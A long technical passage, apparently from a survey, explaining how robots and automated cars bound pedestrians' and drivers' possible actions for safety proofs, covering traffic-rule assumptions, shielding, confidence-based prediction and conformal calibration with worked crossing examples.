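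In one of the failures, a cyclist was riding where the map had no lane for cyclists. The program treated this as leaving the road, so it dropped the assumption that the cyclist would stay on the road and predicted the cyclist's movement from the acceleration limit alone. The map also lacked the right-of-way information that would have ruled out an oncoming vehicle entering the car's lane, and the planner found no safe path. Cyclists broke the road and lane rules in 31.07% of records, so faulty maps may widen the bound much more often than reckless cyclists do.

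The method suits violations that last, such as speeding or driving the wrong way, but it can't help with a pedestrian who waits at the kerb, breaking no rule, and then steps out. By the time the program drops the assumption, the pedestrian has already acted outside the predicted set. For collisions that have become unavoidable, Koschi and Althoff suggest switching to a mode that only tries to reduce the damage.

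### Braking when necessary

A designer can also leave ordinary behaviour almost unrestricted and assume only that people react to danger. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (Inala, Ma and colleagues, 2021) develops this approach for robots that share a road with human drivers. The designer specifies *backup actions*, which are limited evasive moves such as braking while steering within some range, rather than listing every lawful move. The paper contrasts this with RSS, which requires designers to define all the actions the automated car may take and gives formal definitions for only a few scenarios, such as changing lanes.

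They make three assumptions about the driver:

- The driver puts avoiding a collision above everything else.
- The driver allows for the possibility that the robot will carry out its own backup action, such as braking gradually.
- If the driver can no longer be sure of avoiding a collision, they take some action from the backup set.

As long as the driver can still guarantee their own safety, the bound contains every action that leaves them able to do so, including speeding and cutting in. Once they can't, it contains only the backup actions. It therefore excludes continuing to accelerate into a robot that the driver sees slowing down. The designer doesn't have to predict which backup action the driver will choose, and can include more of them to be cautious.

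The robot uses these assumptions to check each move its ordinary controller proposes. It works out the state the move would lead to, then computes a region that contains every state that could follow if the robot braked from there while the driver took any sequence of backup actions. If the region contains no collision and both vehicles always come to rest, the robot makes the move. Otherwise it brakes immediately. Inala and colleagues prove that, if both vehicles start at rest, this procedure prevents collisions with any driver who satisfies the assumptions.

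They tested it in simulations of merging, crossing a junction, and turning left across oncoming traffic. The robot's ordinary controller ignored people and headed for its goal as fast as it could. When the program checked its moves, the robot assumed that a driver in difficulty would brake at least half as hard as the robot and steer by no more than 18 degrees. For comparison, they used a more cautious controller that used people's current velocity to predict where they would go and tried to avoid them.

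With simulated people, the checked robot had no collisions in 100 runs per setting, while the cautious controller had some. The checked robot also reached its goal much faster. Inala and colleagues then had 18 people drive against the robot using a keyboard, and asked them to put safety first but try to reach their goal before the robot. The checked robot was again much faster than the cautious controller, but somewhat less safe.

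The collisions are consistent with the proof, because some real drivers evidently didn't react as it assumed. Inala and colleagues had tuned the backup actions to be as aggressive as possible while still safe for the simulated people. Keyboard driving in a race is a poor guide to how people behave on a road, where a crash can injure them. Even so, the result is a reason not to choose the numbers from simulated people. Inala and colleagues suggest more conservative settings, tuned to data from real drivers.

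The people most likely to break this assumption are those who don't notice the danger or can't respond in time, such as a driver reading a phone, a person with slow reactions or a small child. Inala and colleagues don't require anyone to swerve, and they assume a reasonable amount of time to brake. The robot's backup action also has to suit the place. In further simulations, the robot pulled over on a motorway and drove clear of a junction before stopping, with no collisions in either case.

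### No knowingly harmful act

Bajcsy and Fisac's rule excluding recklessness assumes the most about people, because it depends on the person's state of mind. At the crossing, the robot could remove "run" from the action set for somebody who has seen the robot and understands that it is about to move.

This assumption holds only if the AI is right about what the person understands and the person wants to avoid the harm. Bajcsy and Fisac use it to illustrate what a bound can express, and they don't measure how often people keep to it. A child may say they understand a warning when they don't. Someone with dementia may understand it and forget it a minute later. A person who intends to hurt themselves knows the consequences and acts because of them. Bajcsy and Fisac mention a case in which a language model's dialogue fuelled a person's thoughts of self-harm. If the failure set includes self-harm,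 the assumption can exclude the actions that the safety analysis most needs to consider.

Errors are also more serious here than in Koschi and Althoff's scheme, which widens the bound when somebody appears to misbehave, so a false reading usually just delays the car. A rule about awareness narrows the bound when somebody appears to understand, so a false reading can leave a person unprotected.

### Who answers for a broken assumption

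When a person takes an action outside the bound and gets hurt, the safety proof is still correct. Bajcsy and Fisac point out that, under a hard guarantee, a failure can only come from a violated assumption. This makes it easy to blame the person who violated it.

Koschi and Althoff come fairly close to this view. They aim for "legal safety", meaning the automated car never causes an accident, though others may still crash into it. They argue that a guarantee under legal assumptions is better than none, which is reasonable up to a point, since no car can prevent every collision. Inala and colleagues call their guarantee "safety modulo fault", but say explicitly that "fault" does not mean the human is to blame. The designer remains responsible for choosing assumptions that reasonable drivers satisfy.

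The two views lead to different conclusions when a nine-year-old runs into the road at 3 m/s. The child has exceeded the pedestrian speed limit in the list and ignored the car's right of way, so the car may well have met the standard for legal safety. But the designer chose that limit without any input from the child, and children regularly exceed it.

Designers also benefit from strong assumptions, which let the product move faster and make some accidents count as violations by the public instead of failures of the system. People outside the company therefore have good reason to examine the assumptions. Bajcsy and Fisac expect safety mechanisms of this kind to need standardisation and regulatory oversight. According to ISO, trade unions, consumers and organisations for people with special needs could take part in drafting the machinery standard. The IEEE working group says it aims for guidance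 based on industry consensus, which gives less assurance that pedestrians had a say.

An outside reviewer can check these assumptions without understanding the planning software. For example, someone who has watched children leave a school at the end of the day can see that a 2 m/s limit on pedestrian speed is too low for that street.

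## Building the bound from a model of the person

Bounds based on speed limits and traffic rules are the same for everyone until someone breaks a limit or rule. A robot that has watched a person for a few seconds has evidence about where that person is going, and a model of how people pursue their goals can turn this evidence into a probability for each possible next action. The designer then needs a way to turn these probabilities into a set of actions, and a way to enlarge the set when the model turns out to be wrong about the person.

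### Keeping the likely actions

Bansal and colleagues begin with a list of aims the person might have, such as the doors of a room, and a probability for each action given each aim. Their robot holds a belief $b$, which assigns a probability to each aim $g$. If the person is at position $x$, the overall probability of an action $a$ is the average over the aims, weighted by the belief:

$$p(a \mid z) = \sum_g b(g)\, p(a \mid x, g).$$

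The bound contains every action whose probability reaches a threshold $\delta$:

$$\hat{\mathcal{A}}^{H}(z) = \{\, a : p(a \mid z) \ge \delta \,\}.$$

At the crossing, a belief of 0.8 in door A gives probabilities of 0.05 for standing, 0.59 for walking ahead, 0.166 for turning left, 0.164 for turning right and 0.03 for running. A threshold of 0.1 keeps "ahead", "left" and "right", and the robot may set off at once.

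Running has a probability of 3% whichever door the person wants, so no change of belief could bring it into this bound. The belief matters more to a robot whose route passes on the person's left. If $b_B$ is the probability of door B, turning left has an overall probability of $0.02 + 0.73\,b_B$, which reaches 0.1 when $b_B$ is about 11%. The bound excludes "left" when $b_B$ is below that value, and excludes "right" when $b_B$ is above about 56%.

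The threshold takes no account of harm. It removes "stand" and "run" for the same reason, although only one of them could put the person in front of the robot. A designer can keep "run" by lowering $\delta$ to 0.03, but "stand" then comes back too. (Choosing $\delta$ from data is a matter of calibration.)

### Predicting the belief along with the person

A plan that lasts several seconds needs a bound for each later moment, and those bounds depend on what the robot will have seen by then. Suppose that the person now chooses afresh every second, with the same probabilities as before. If they turn left, Bayes' rule raises the probability of door B from 0.2 to

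$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.75}{0.2 \times 0.75 + 0.8 \times 0.02} = \frac{0.15}{0.166} \approx 0.90.$$

The robot can work this out before the person moves, and do the same for the other allowable actions.

| If the person first | Probability of door B becomes | Allowable actions in the next second |
|---|---|---|
| walks ahead | 0.05 | ahead, right |
| turns left | 0.90 | ahead, left |
| turns right | 0.02 | ahead, right |

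The prediction therefore moves the person's position and the robot's belief forward together:

1. Start from the measured position and the current belief.
2. Compute the overall probabilities and keep the actions that reach $\delta$.
3. For each of these actions, work out where the person would be and what the robot would then believe.
4. Repeat from every resulting pair of position and belief until the end of the planning period.

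Bansal and colleagues call the collection of pairs a *belief-augmented forward reachable set*. Dropping the beliefs from the pairs leaves the positions the robot has to avoid. At the crossing, 6 of the 25 possible two-second sequences remain.

Their version runs in continuous time. The belief moves towards the value given by Bayes' rule at a rate that depends on how often the robot observes the person, and an extra term can allow for people changing their minds. A numerical solver computes the reachable pairs on a grid. For a walker with two possible goals, the grid has three dimensions, two for position and one for the belief, and each additional goal adds another.

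With a threshold of zero, the predicted region contains exactly the places to which a full probability forecast would give any chance. As the threshold rises, the region shrinks, and it can shrink around the wrong goal. In one example, the robot starts with a probability of 0.8 for one of two goals. If the threshold is high, only movements towards that goal remain after the first step. Each imagined movement then strengthens the robot's belief in that goal and further excludes the other. With a threshold of 0.1, the predicted region spreads towards both goals.

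### When the bound leaves out the person's real aim

Bansal and colleagues' guarantee requires that every action $a$ that is likely given the person's true aim $g^*$ is also likely under the robot's belief:

$$p(a \mid x, g^*) \ge \delta \;\Rightarrow\; p(a \mid z) \ge \delta.$$

At the crossing, a probability of 0.2 for door B satisfies the condition. The likely actions for someone heading to door B are walking ahead (0.15) and turning left (0.75), and the bound contains both. If this person walks ahead for one second, the probability of door B falls to 0.05 and the overall probability of a left turn falls to 0.057. The bound then excludes "left", even though someone going to door B still turns left 75% of the time. The condition therefore fails after one ordinary step, and the person's next action will probably be outside the bound.

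The robot doesn't know the true aim, so it can't test the condition for that aim, but a designer can test it for every aim on the list. The overall probability of an action is never less than $b(g^*)\,p(a \mid x, g^*)$. A left turn therefore stays in the bound as long as the robot gives door B a probability of at least $0.1/0.75$, or about 13%. The exact figure is 11%, because people heading for door A occasionally turn left too. If an action has a probability of only 0.15 under the true aim, the robot must give that aim a probability of at least 67% to keep the action in the bound, unless the action is also likely under the other aims. Keeping a minimum probability on every aim would prevent the worst of these failures, but the robot would then have to allow for left turns even after a long run of evidence that the person wants door A.

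No such adjustment covers an aim that is missing from the list. In the test with an unlisted goal midway between two listed ones, the robot began with equal belief in the two listed goals, and the predicted region still included the path straight ahead even with a threshold of 0.2. In the TurtleBot trials, a motion-capture system measured the participant's position 200 times a second, so these trials tested a wrong model of the person's aim with almost perfect information about where the person was. The belief covers only the person's aim. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) lists this joint prediction of position and belief among related methods, and accounts for uncertainty in the estimated state by adding the size of the likely estimation error to the safety calculation.

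Bansal and colleagues also calculated how long a robot would need to recognise which of two types of walker it was watching. One type walks straight ahead with slight variation, and the other heads in a random direction at every moment. The robot initially gives the straight walker a probability of 0.1 and has to reach 0.9. This takes at least 3.2 seconds, if the person walks straight, and at most 11.2 seconds, if the person keeps to an angle of about 15 degrees, the least typical heading that the calculation still allows a straight walker. These limits are computed for a simple model, not measured in people, but they show that somebody can behave within the model for more than ten seconds and still leave the robot unsure.

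### Widening the bound when the model predicts badly

A belief about doors can only move between the doors on the list. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, added a belief about how well the model as a whole describes the person. Their model gives each action a score $Q(x,a)$ for how well it serves the assumed aim, and makes actions exponentially more likely the higher they score:

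$$p(a \mid x, \beta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(x,a')}}.$$

In the main example, the person's aim is to reach a known place in a room, and a step scores lower the farther the person would walk in total by starting with it. Cognitive scientists call $\beta$ the rationality coefficient. A very high $\beta$ describes someone who always takes the best action, while at zero every action is equally likely.

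Fisac and colleagues interpret $\beta$ as the robot's confidence in its model. Suppose a person heading for the door walks around a puddle of coffee that is missing from the robot's model. Under that model the route looks poor, so the best-fitting $\beta$ is low. The low value reflects the missing puddle rather than any flaw in the person's reasoning.

Suppose door A is the only door in the robot's model of the crossing, and the door A probabilities in the original table are for $\beta = 1$. Changing $\beta$ then means raising each of these probabilities to the power $\beta$ and rescaling them to add up to one.

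| $\beta$ | Stand | Ahead | Left | Right | Run | Bound with $\delta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.918 | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.002 | ahead |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.03 | ahead, right |
| 0.5 | 0.123 | 0.459 | 0.078 | 0.245 | 0.095 | stand, ahead, right |
| 0.25 | 0.166 | 0.321 | 0.132 | 0.235 | 0.146 | all five |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | all five |

Falling confidence brings "run" into the bound, which no change of belief about the doors could do, and the robot then has to wait.

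The robot infers $\beta$ from what the person does. Fisac and colleagues keep a probability for each of about ten values of $\beta$ and update them with Bayes' rule after every observed movement. Between observations the probabilities slowly even out, so old evidence counts for less. The same calculation can estimate the person's aims and $\beta$ together.

At the crossing, a left turn is ten times as likely under $\beta = 0$ as under $\beta = 1$. If the robot considers only these two values and starts with a 10% probability on $\beta = 0$, seeing one left turn raises that probability to 53%. The overall probability of running then rises from 0.047 to about 0.12, which is enough to put "run" in the bound.

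### When the threshold leaves nothing

The table's results depend on there being five actions. If the designer instead divides the person's movements into fifty combinations of heading and speed, each has a probability of 0.02 when $\beta$ is zero, so a threshold of 0.1 excludes them all and leaves an empty set. Every plan is trivially safe against an empty set, so the robot would accept any plan when its model had failed completely.

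The most likely of $n$ actions always has a probability of at least $1/n$, so a threshold of $1/n$ or lower always keeps at least one action in the bound. With fifty actions, that threshold is 0.02, which would also keep many rare actions when the model is working well. For continuous headings, the threshold applies to a probability density, and it can also be set too high. If a person is equally likely to walk in any direction, the density is about 0.16 per radian, so a threshold of 0.2 would exclude every direction.

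Shih's steering limits avoid the problem because the program always uses the $k$ most likely control inputs, however small their probabilities, so the range is never empty. But the range can still miss what people do. In an illustration with five nested sets, the smallest contained 75.2% of the recorded trajectories. More than doubling the margin raised this only to 77.5%, while the set with the full physical limits contained them all. The gain may have been small because the participants could steer only fully left, fully right or straight ahead. The wider margin stopped at 90% of the full turning rate, so a range centred on "straight ahead" would still have missed every turn.

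### Forty-eight recorded walks

Fisac and colleagues tested confidence inference on 48 walks by 16 people. They recorded the walks with motion capture and replayed them while a simulated quadcopter (a small drone with four rotors) flew to its goal through the same space. The robot used the full probabilities rather than a set of allowable actions, and rejected any point on its route where the estimated chance of a collision exceeded 1%. The study therefore tests how well confidence inference adjusts a forecast. A designer who wants a predictive action bound has to add the threshold that turns the probabilities into a set of actions.

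They compared the adaptive robot with one that fixed $\beta$ at 0.05, and so had little confidence in its model, and one that fixed it at 10. When people walked straight to a goal in the robot's model, all three robots did about equally well. In a setting with a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's map, the adaptive robot almost always kept a safe distance, while the other two came closer to the person and took longer. When people walked in a triangle, with two known goals and an unmodelled return to the start, all three robots kept similar distances, but the adaptive one finished several seconds sooner.

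Oddly, the low-confidence robot came closer to people avoiding the spill than the adaptive one did. Fisac and colleagues don't explain this, but a 1% ceiling has a weakness much like that of the empty set, because a very uncertain forecast spreads its probability thinly. The collision zone in the simulation was a square 0.3 m across, in a room 3.66 m across, so a forecast spread evenly over the floor would put only about 0.7% of its probability there, which is under the limit wherever the robot flies. The robot's allowance for its own tracking errors enlarges the zone and raises this figure. A set of allowable actions isn't diluted in this way, because the plan must be safe against every action in the set, regardless of its probability.

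The two fixed settings are also extremes, so the comparison doesn't show how much inferring $\beta$ improves on a single, carefully tuned moderate value. And because the robot flew among recordings, nobody could react to it.

### Confidence in a neural predictor

A score for each action is easy to write for a person walking to a door, but much harder for a driver responding to lanes, signs and other cars, so engineers often use neural networks to predict drivers instead. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) extended confidence inference to Trajectron++, a published network that predicts one bell curve over a driver's steering and another over acceleration.

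In their version, $\beta$ ranges from 0.03 to 1, and the program divides the variance of each curve by it. A value of 1 leaves the prediction unchanged, while 0.03 makes the curve almost six times as wide. After each observed action, the program compares how well the original and widest curves would have predicted it, and sets $\beta$ to a weighted average of the two extremes. It then trims the curve to a range around the mean and assumes the driver could take any action in that range.

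Recomputing the reachable set whenever $\beta$ changed would be too slow for a moving car, so Nakamura and Bansal treat the limits on the driver's actions as extra quantities in the state and compute the reachable sets for all of them in advance. The resulting problem has 14 dimensions. Grid methods can usually handle only about six, a limit that a walker with five possible goals already reaches, so they trained another neural network to approximate the solution. A collision check on the road then takes about 4 milliseconds, but the set is only as accurate as the network.

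They chose two scenes from the nuScenes driving dataset where they expected Trajectron++ to predict badly. In one, a driver starts a U-turn from the rightmost lane. In the other, a driver ignores a stop sign while the neighbouring cars remain stationary, which biases the network towards predicting that this car will too. The simulated automated car approached both junctions at 21 m/s.

| Scene | Warning distance with confidence inference | Warning distance without it |
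|---|---|---|
| U-turn | 52.46 m before the stop line | 10.49 m |
| Stop sign | 47.8 m | 5.83 m |

The longer distances let the car stop before the line by braking at between 4 and 5 m/s². Without confidence inference, the car collided in both scenes despite braking at its limit of 10 m/s², since stopping from 21 m/s at that rate takes 22 m. In the U-turn scene, the warning came about two seconds earlier.

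These scenes show that the mechanism can work, but not how often it helps. Nakamura and Bansal picked them for their difficulty and adjusted the lowest $\beta$ by hand until the car behaved safely in both without being too cautious. Confidence in the predictor fell sharply at the start of the U-turn for every value they tried. Higher values mainly made it recover more slowly afterwards.

The trimming also kept only the middle 7.5% of the curve, which extends less than a tenth of a standard deviation either side of the mean. Even at the lowest confidence, the range reached only about 0.54 standard deviations from the mean, which covers about 41% of what the network had originally predicted. Steering one standard deviation from the prediction would therefore fall outside the bound at every level of confidence.

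The range is narrow because the reachable set lets the driver hold the most extreme allowable action for the whole three seconds, so even a modest range at each moment grows into a large area. Nakamura and Bansal chose 7.5% because the resulting areas resembled those from randomly sampling the network's predictions. That may be a sensible way to match the area, but the safety argument applies to actions, and many ordinary actions fall outside the range.

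### Faster predictions for several people

Earlier robots had to move slowly because forecasts took so long to compute, and demonstrations involved at most two people. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) addressed these more practical limits in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*. Like Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues in *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, they infer each person's goal and $\beta$ together and allow both to change.

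Their program represents the forecast with 8,192 simulated copies of the person. It draws a goal and a value of $\beta$ for each copy from the current belief, then repeatedly draws a movement and advances the copy. A graphics processor moves all the copies at once, so a ten-step forecast for one person takes about 8 milliseconds. This is 300 times as fast as their plain Python program on an ordinary processor and about 29 times as fast as a compiled version on that same ordinary processor.

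The speed comes partly from having each copy keep the goal and confidence it drew at the start. Unlike the belief-augmented set, the forecast therefore doesn't account for what the robot would learn along the way. Random sampling can also miss rare sequences. If a movement has a probability of 3% at each step, three in a row would appear in fewer than one copy on average. The planner's penalty applied only where the probability of a collision was at least 10%, so it would not have applied to the runner at the crossing.

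Lu and colleagues tested the system with up to five people walking between changing goals in a 9.6 by 5.4 m room. With five people, the program made 11 forecasts a second and the robot averaged 0.7 m/s. With two people and a different planner, it made 45 forecasts a second and the robot reached 1.1 m/s. They report some near-misses, which they attribute to tracking and model errors, and noticed that people often changed course in response to the robot.

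At first the forecasts for several people filled most of the free space and made the robot too cautious. Lu and colleagues fixed this by manually adding a rule that gave fast movements almost no probability when the camera detected somebody standing still. The robot could then get past people standing around. At the crossing, however, the same rule would remove "run" for a person standing still, and running is the one action that makes it dangerous to start immediately.

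### The delay before confidence falls

Confidence inference reacts too late when somebody stands quietly and then runs, as does dropping traffic rules once a person breaks them. Even when there are earlier signs, the robot needs time to interpret them. For example, if the robot at the crossing initially gave $\beta = 0$ a probability of 1% instead of 10%, it would need to see two left turns before "run" entered the bound.

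*Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) calculates the shortest time in which a robot could become 90% certain that its model of a simulated walker in a bookshop is wrong. The robot assumed that the person was heading for the door and observed them about every 0.45 seconds. The analysis treats the robot's belief as a system driven by the person's movements, and finds the movements that bring the robot to that certainty fastest.

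When the robot started from even odds, the shortest delay ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds (two to six observations), depending on where the person stood. In the open space near the door, somebody who doesn't want to leave can walk away from the door. In a cramped corner, every movement that avoids the shelves is also a plausible way to the door, so no movement reveals much about whether the person wants to leave. The delay was longer when the robot started out more confident in its model. Real people don't try to be informative, so delays with them would usually be longer than these.

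Bajcsy and colleagues advise designers to make robots replan faster than this shortest delay and be more cautious around people in confined spaces. Frequent replanning lets the robot respond promptly to a drop in confidence, but it doesn't make the drop happen sooner. The runner at the crossing arrives after 2 seconds, which is less than the delay in the worst parts of the bookshop.

The same method gives the longest time the robot might need to tell two aims apart, which a planner can take into account. Bajcsy and colleagues simulated an automated car turning left across a junction while an oncoming car might go straight on or turn. A *contingency plan* guards against both possibilities up to a chosen moment and then splits into a separate plan for each. They compared splitting after a fixed 0.33 seconds with splitting at the computed worst-case time, under starting beliefs about the other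 car that were correct, evenly split or wrong.

| Plan | Starting belief | Average distance left to the goal | Average smallest gap between the cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard against both throughout | not used | 6.88 m | 0.73 m |
| Split after 0.33 s | correct | 5.13 m | 0.19 m |
| Split after 0.33 s | even | 6.10 m | −0.76 m |
| Split after 0.33 s | wrong | 5.13 m | −1.55 m |
| Split at the worst-case time | correct | 2.33 m | 0.58 m |
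| Split at the worst-case time | even | 3.42 m | 0.55 m |
| Split at the worst-case time | wrong | 5.25 m | 0.54 m |

A negative gap means the cars overlapped. Waiting for the worst-case time kept the average gap above half a metre even when the starting belief was wrong, and the car still got further than one that guarded against both possibilities throughout. The gaps varied between trials by more than their average, so the averages don't show that every trial was collision-free.

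Bajcsy and colleagues also limited the worst case. The other driver could steer in any of three ways, but only if the model gave that choice a probability of at least 0.27 for the driver's true aim. Without such a limit, a driver could hide their aim indefinitely, and the car would never have a safe moment to split its plan. The computed time is therefore only as reliable as the model's description of how a driver with that aim behaves.

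## Calibrating the bound on data and testing it

A bound built from a model still contains a number that the designer has to choose, such as the threshold $\delta$ below which the bound excludes an action. Nakamura and Bansal chose theirs by matching areas, and their bound left out many ordinary actions. *Conformal prediction* sets the number from records of what people did, so that a new person's action falls inside the bound with a probability the designer picks in advance. The share of actions that fall inside the bound is its *coverage*.

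### Setting the threshold from recorded cases

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the usual version, split conformal prediction. The designer sets aside $n$ recorded cases that the predictor never saw in training, chooses a tolerated escape rate $\alpha$, and then does the following:

1. Score each case by how badly the prediction fitted. If the model gives probabilities, a simple score is one minus the probability it gave to the action the person took.
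2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it $\hat q$.
3. In a new situation, admit every action that scores no worse:

$$\hat{\mathcal{A}}^{H}(z) = \{\, a : 1 - p(a \mid z) \le \hat q \,\}.$$

With 99 cases and $\alpha = 0.05$, $\hat q$ is the 95th score. The bound has the same form as before, with $\delta = 1 - \hat q$.

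The guarantee requires the recorded cases and the new one to be *exchangeable*, which means that every order of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one population meet this condition. If no two scores are equal, the new person's score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks when sorted with the 99 old ones. It is no higher than the 95th-lowest old score exactly when its rank, counting from the lowest, is 95 or less, which has a probability of 95%. Ties can raise this probability but not lower it.

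The guarantee does not depend on the model being accurate. A poor model produces large sets, which a robot can treat as a cue to slow down or ask for help.

The 95% coverage is an average over possible sets of 99 records. About one set in twenty gives a threshold whose true coverage is below 91%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using around 1,000 records. With a target of 90%, true coverage is then typically between 88% and 92%.

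### A valid set that leaves out the runner

Suppose that the designer has records of 99 people at the crossing, that the robot's model gave door A a probability of 0.8 each time, and that people chose door A almost exactly that often.

| Action | Score | People | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk ahead | 0.410 | 59 | 1–59 |
| Turn left | 0.834 | 16 | 60–75 |
| Turn right | 0.836 | 16 | 76–91 |
| Stand | 0.950 | 5 | 92–96 |
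| Run | 0.970 | 3 | 97–99 |

The 95th score is 0.95, so the bound includes every action except "run". It covers 97% of people, more than the target, but it lets the robot set off immediately into the path of anyone who runs.

The statistics are correct, but coverage, like a hand-chosen threshold, weights actions by how often people take them, not by the harm they could do. A target of 98% would put "run" back in the set, because the 98th score belongs to a runner. But a 99.9% set could still omit an action that one person in 2,000 takes, and a 99.9% target needs at least 999 recorded cases.

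Angelopoulos and Bates also describe calibrating each action separately, so that the bound covers 95% of the people who run, 95% of those who stand, and so on. With fewer than 19 examples of an action, the required rank is higher than the number of scores, so the threshold is infinite and the action always stays in the bound. This is the case for "run", which has only three examples. If 3% of people run, the designer would have to record about 630 people to collect 19 runners. The bound could then drop "run" where the model gives it an unusually low probability. But harmless rare actions get the same protection, so the robot may lose time guarding against them.

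### Limiting expected harm

*Conformal risk control*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), limits an average loss instead of an escape rate. The designer defines a loss that is never more than some maximum $B$, and a family of sets that grow with a parameter $\lambda$. The method picks the smallest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

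where $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ is the average loss over the $n$ recorded cases. The second term allows for the new case turning out as badly as possible. Exchangeability again makes the new case equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its expected loss is at most $\alpha$. If every escape has a loss of 1, the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction.

At the crossing, the designer could count a loss of 1 only if the bound leaves out the person's action and that action would put them in front of a robot that starts at once. If the limit is 0.02, a bound without "run" exceeds it, because the left side is $(3+1)/100 = 0.04$. Adding "run" lowers the left side to 0.01. Whether the bound contains "stand" no longer affects the loss. The designer can therefore add actions to the sets in order of danger, starting with "run", instead of in order of probability.

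A poorly chosen loss can lead to more conflicts. The set that contains only "run" meets this limit, but a robot that waits only for runners then conflicts with the 59% of people who walk ahead. If the designer counts actual conflicts instead, adding "run" to an empty set raises the expected loss from 0.03 to 0.59, but the method requires a loss that never rises as the set grows. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this property, the guarantee can fail almost as badly as the maximum loss allows. They therefore assign each set the largest loss that it or any larger set would produce. At the crossing, this leads to a set with both "run" and "walk ahead", so the robot waits for both. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to losses that can rise as the set grows, provided the procedure is stable, which roughly means that one additional case hardly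 changes its result.

Strict limits on severe harm also require a lot of data. The term $B/(n+1)$ alone must not exceed $\alpha$, so a limit of one serious injury in 10,000 encounters requires at least 9,999 recorded cases, even if nobody was hurt in any of them.

Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, applied the method to a robot's safety margin. The robot tracks a barrier value, which is its squared distance from a person minus 1 m², and avoids actions that would make the value fall too fast as it nears zero. This check relies on predicting the person's next movement, so the robot adds a margin for error. They limited the average loss, defined as the amount by which the prediction error exceeds the margin, to 0.01. Successive moments of one encounter are not exchangeable, so they used a variant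 from *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) that gives recent moments more weight. They then trained a small neural network to set the margin based on the current scene.

They tested the robot in simulated crowds, using a model trained on recordings of real pedestrians. Each figure comes from five layouts with 100 runs each.

| Robot | Collisions | Violations of the safety constraint | Goal reached |
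|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for prediction error | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% |
| Fixed margin | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% |
| Margin adapted to the scene | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% |

Adapting the margin made the robot safer and far more useful than a fixed margin did, but a collision rate of 3% is still high. The theorem covers only a single 0.1-second step. If each of the 80 steps in an eight-second run had an independent 1% chance of failure, about 55% of runs would contain at least one failure. Even at a single step, an average loss of 0.01 gives a 99% chance of safety only with a further margin of at least 1, which the algorithm that Gonzales and colleagues list for running the robot doesn't include. The calibration data and the tests both used simulated people, so the results don't show how well the margin would work with real people.

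### Good averages and badly covered groups

If 4% of the people on a street are children, a bound could miss every child, cover 99% of the adults, and still reach 95% overall. As *CHOIR* (2026), a paper on predicting crash injuries, recounts, statisticians have proved that only trivial sets can guarantee 95% coverage exactly in every individual situation. A designer therefore has to name a limited number of groups in advance and calibrate a threshold for each.

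To use the right threshold, the AI must recognise which group a person belongs to. A car that can't tell a child from a short adult should use whichever threshold gives the larger set of actions.

Small groups also have unreliable thresholds. With 19 recorded children and a target of 95%, there is about a one in seven chance that true coverage for children is below 90%. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) measured a similar problem in predictions for Alzheimer's patients. A single threshold for everyone gave too little coverage to 44% of the high-risk subgroups. The simplest method of calibrating each group separately raised that share to 71%, because the prediction ranges for some rare groups became far too narrow. These percentages come from medical forecasts and don't carry over to pedestrians, but small groups would cause the same statistical problem. A cautious designer can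 use the overall threshold as a minimum, so that a group's own data can widen its bound but can't narrow it until there are enough cases.

### Covering a whole encounter

A robot that plans 20 steps ahead needs the person to stay inside the bound at every step. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) divides the tolerated escape rate equally among the steps. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound), so an escape rate of 0.25% per step keeps the total over 20 steps to at most 5%. With $n$ recorded encounters, the required rank is $\lceil 0.9975\,(n+1) \rceil$, which exceeds $n$ unless the designer has at least 399 encounters.

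Lindemann and colleagues used discs around a pedestrian's predicted positions and tested the method with a simulated car at a busy junction. Their proof assumes that the car's movements don't change how people behave, an assumption that often fails when a robot changes its plan.

Dividing the rate in this way tends to make the discs larger than necessary, because errors occur together. Someone who turns unexpectedly at step 5 is usually still off the predicted path at step 6. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, avoid the union bound by giving each recorded encounter a single score:

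$$R = \max_{t} \; w_t \,\lVert Y_t - \hat Y_t \rVert.$$

Here $Y_t$ is the person's position at step $t$, $\hat Y_t$ is the prediction and $w_t$ is a weight. If conformal prediction gives a threshold $q$ for $R$, then with the chosen probability, discs of radius $q/w_t$ around the predictions contain the person at every step. For 95%, 19 encounters are enough for a finite threshold. With equal weights, the first disc would be as large as the last, although errors usually grow over time. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore use a separate set of recordings to find the weights that give the lowest threshold.

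The same idea works for a bound on actions. The designer scores each encounter by its least expected action, calibrates a threshold on these scores, and applies it at every step. A new person's actions then stay inside the bound for the whole encounter with 95% probability.

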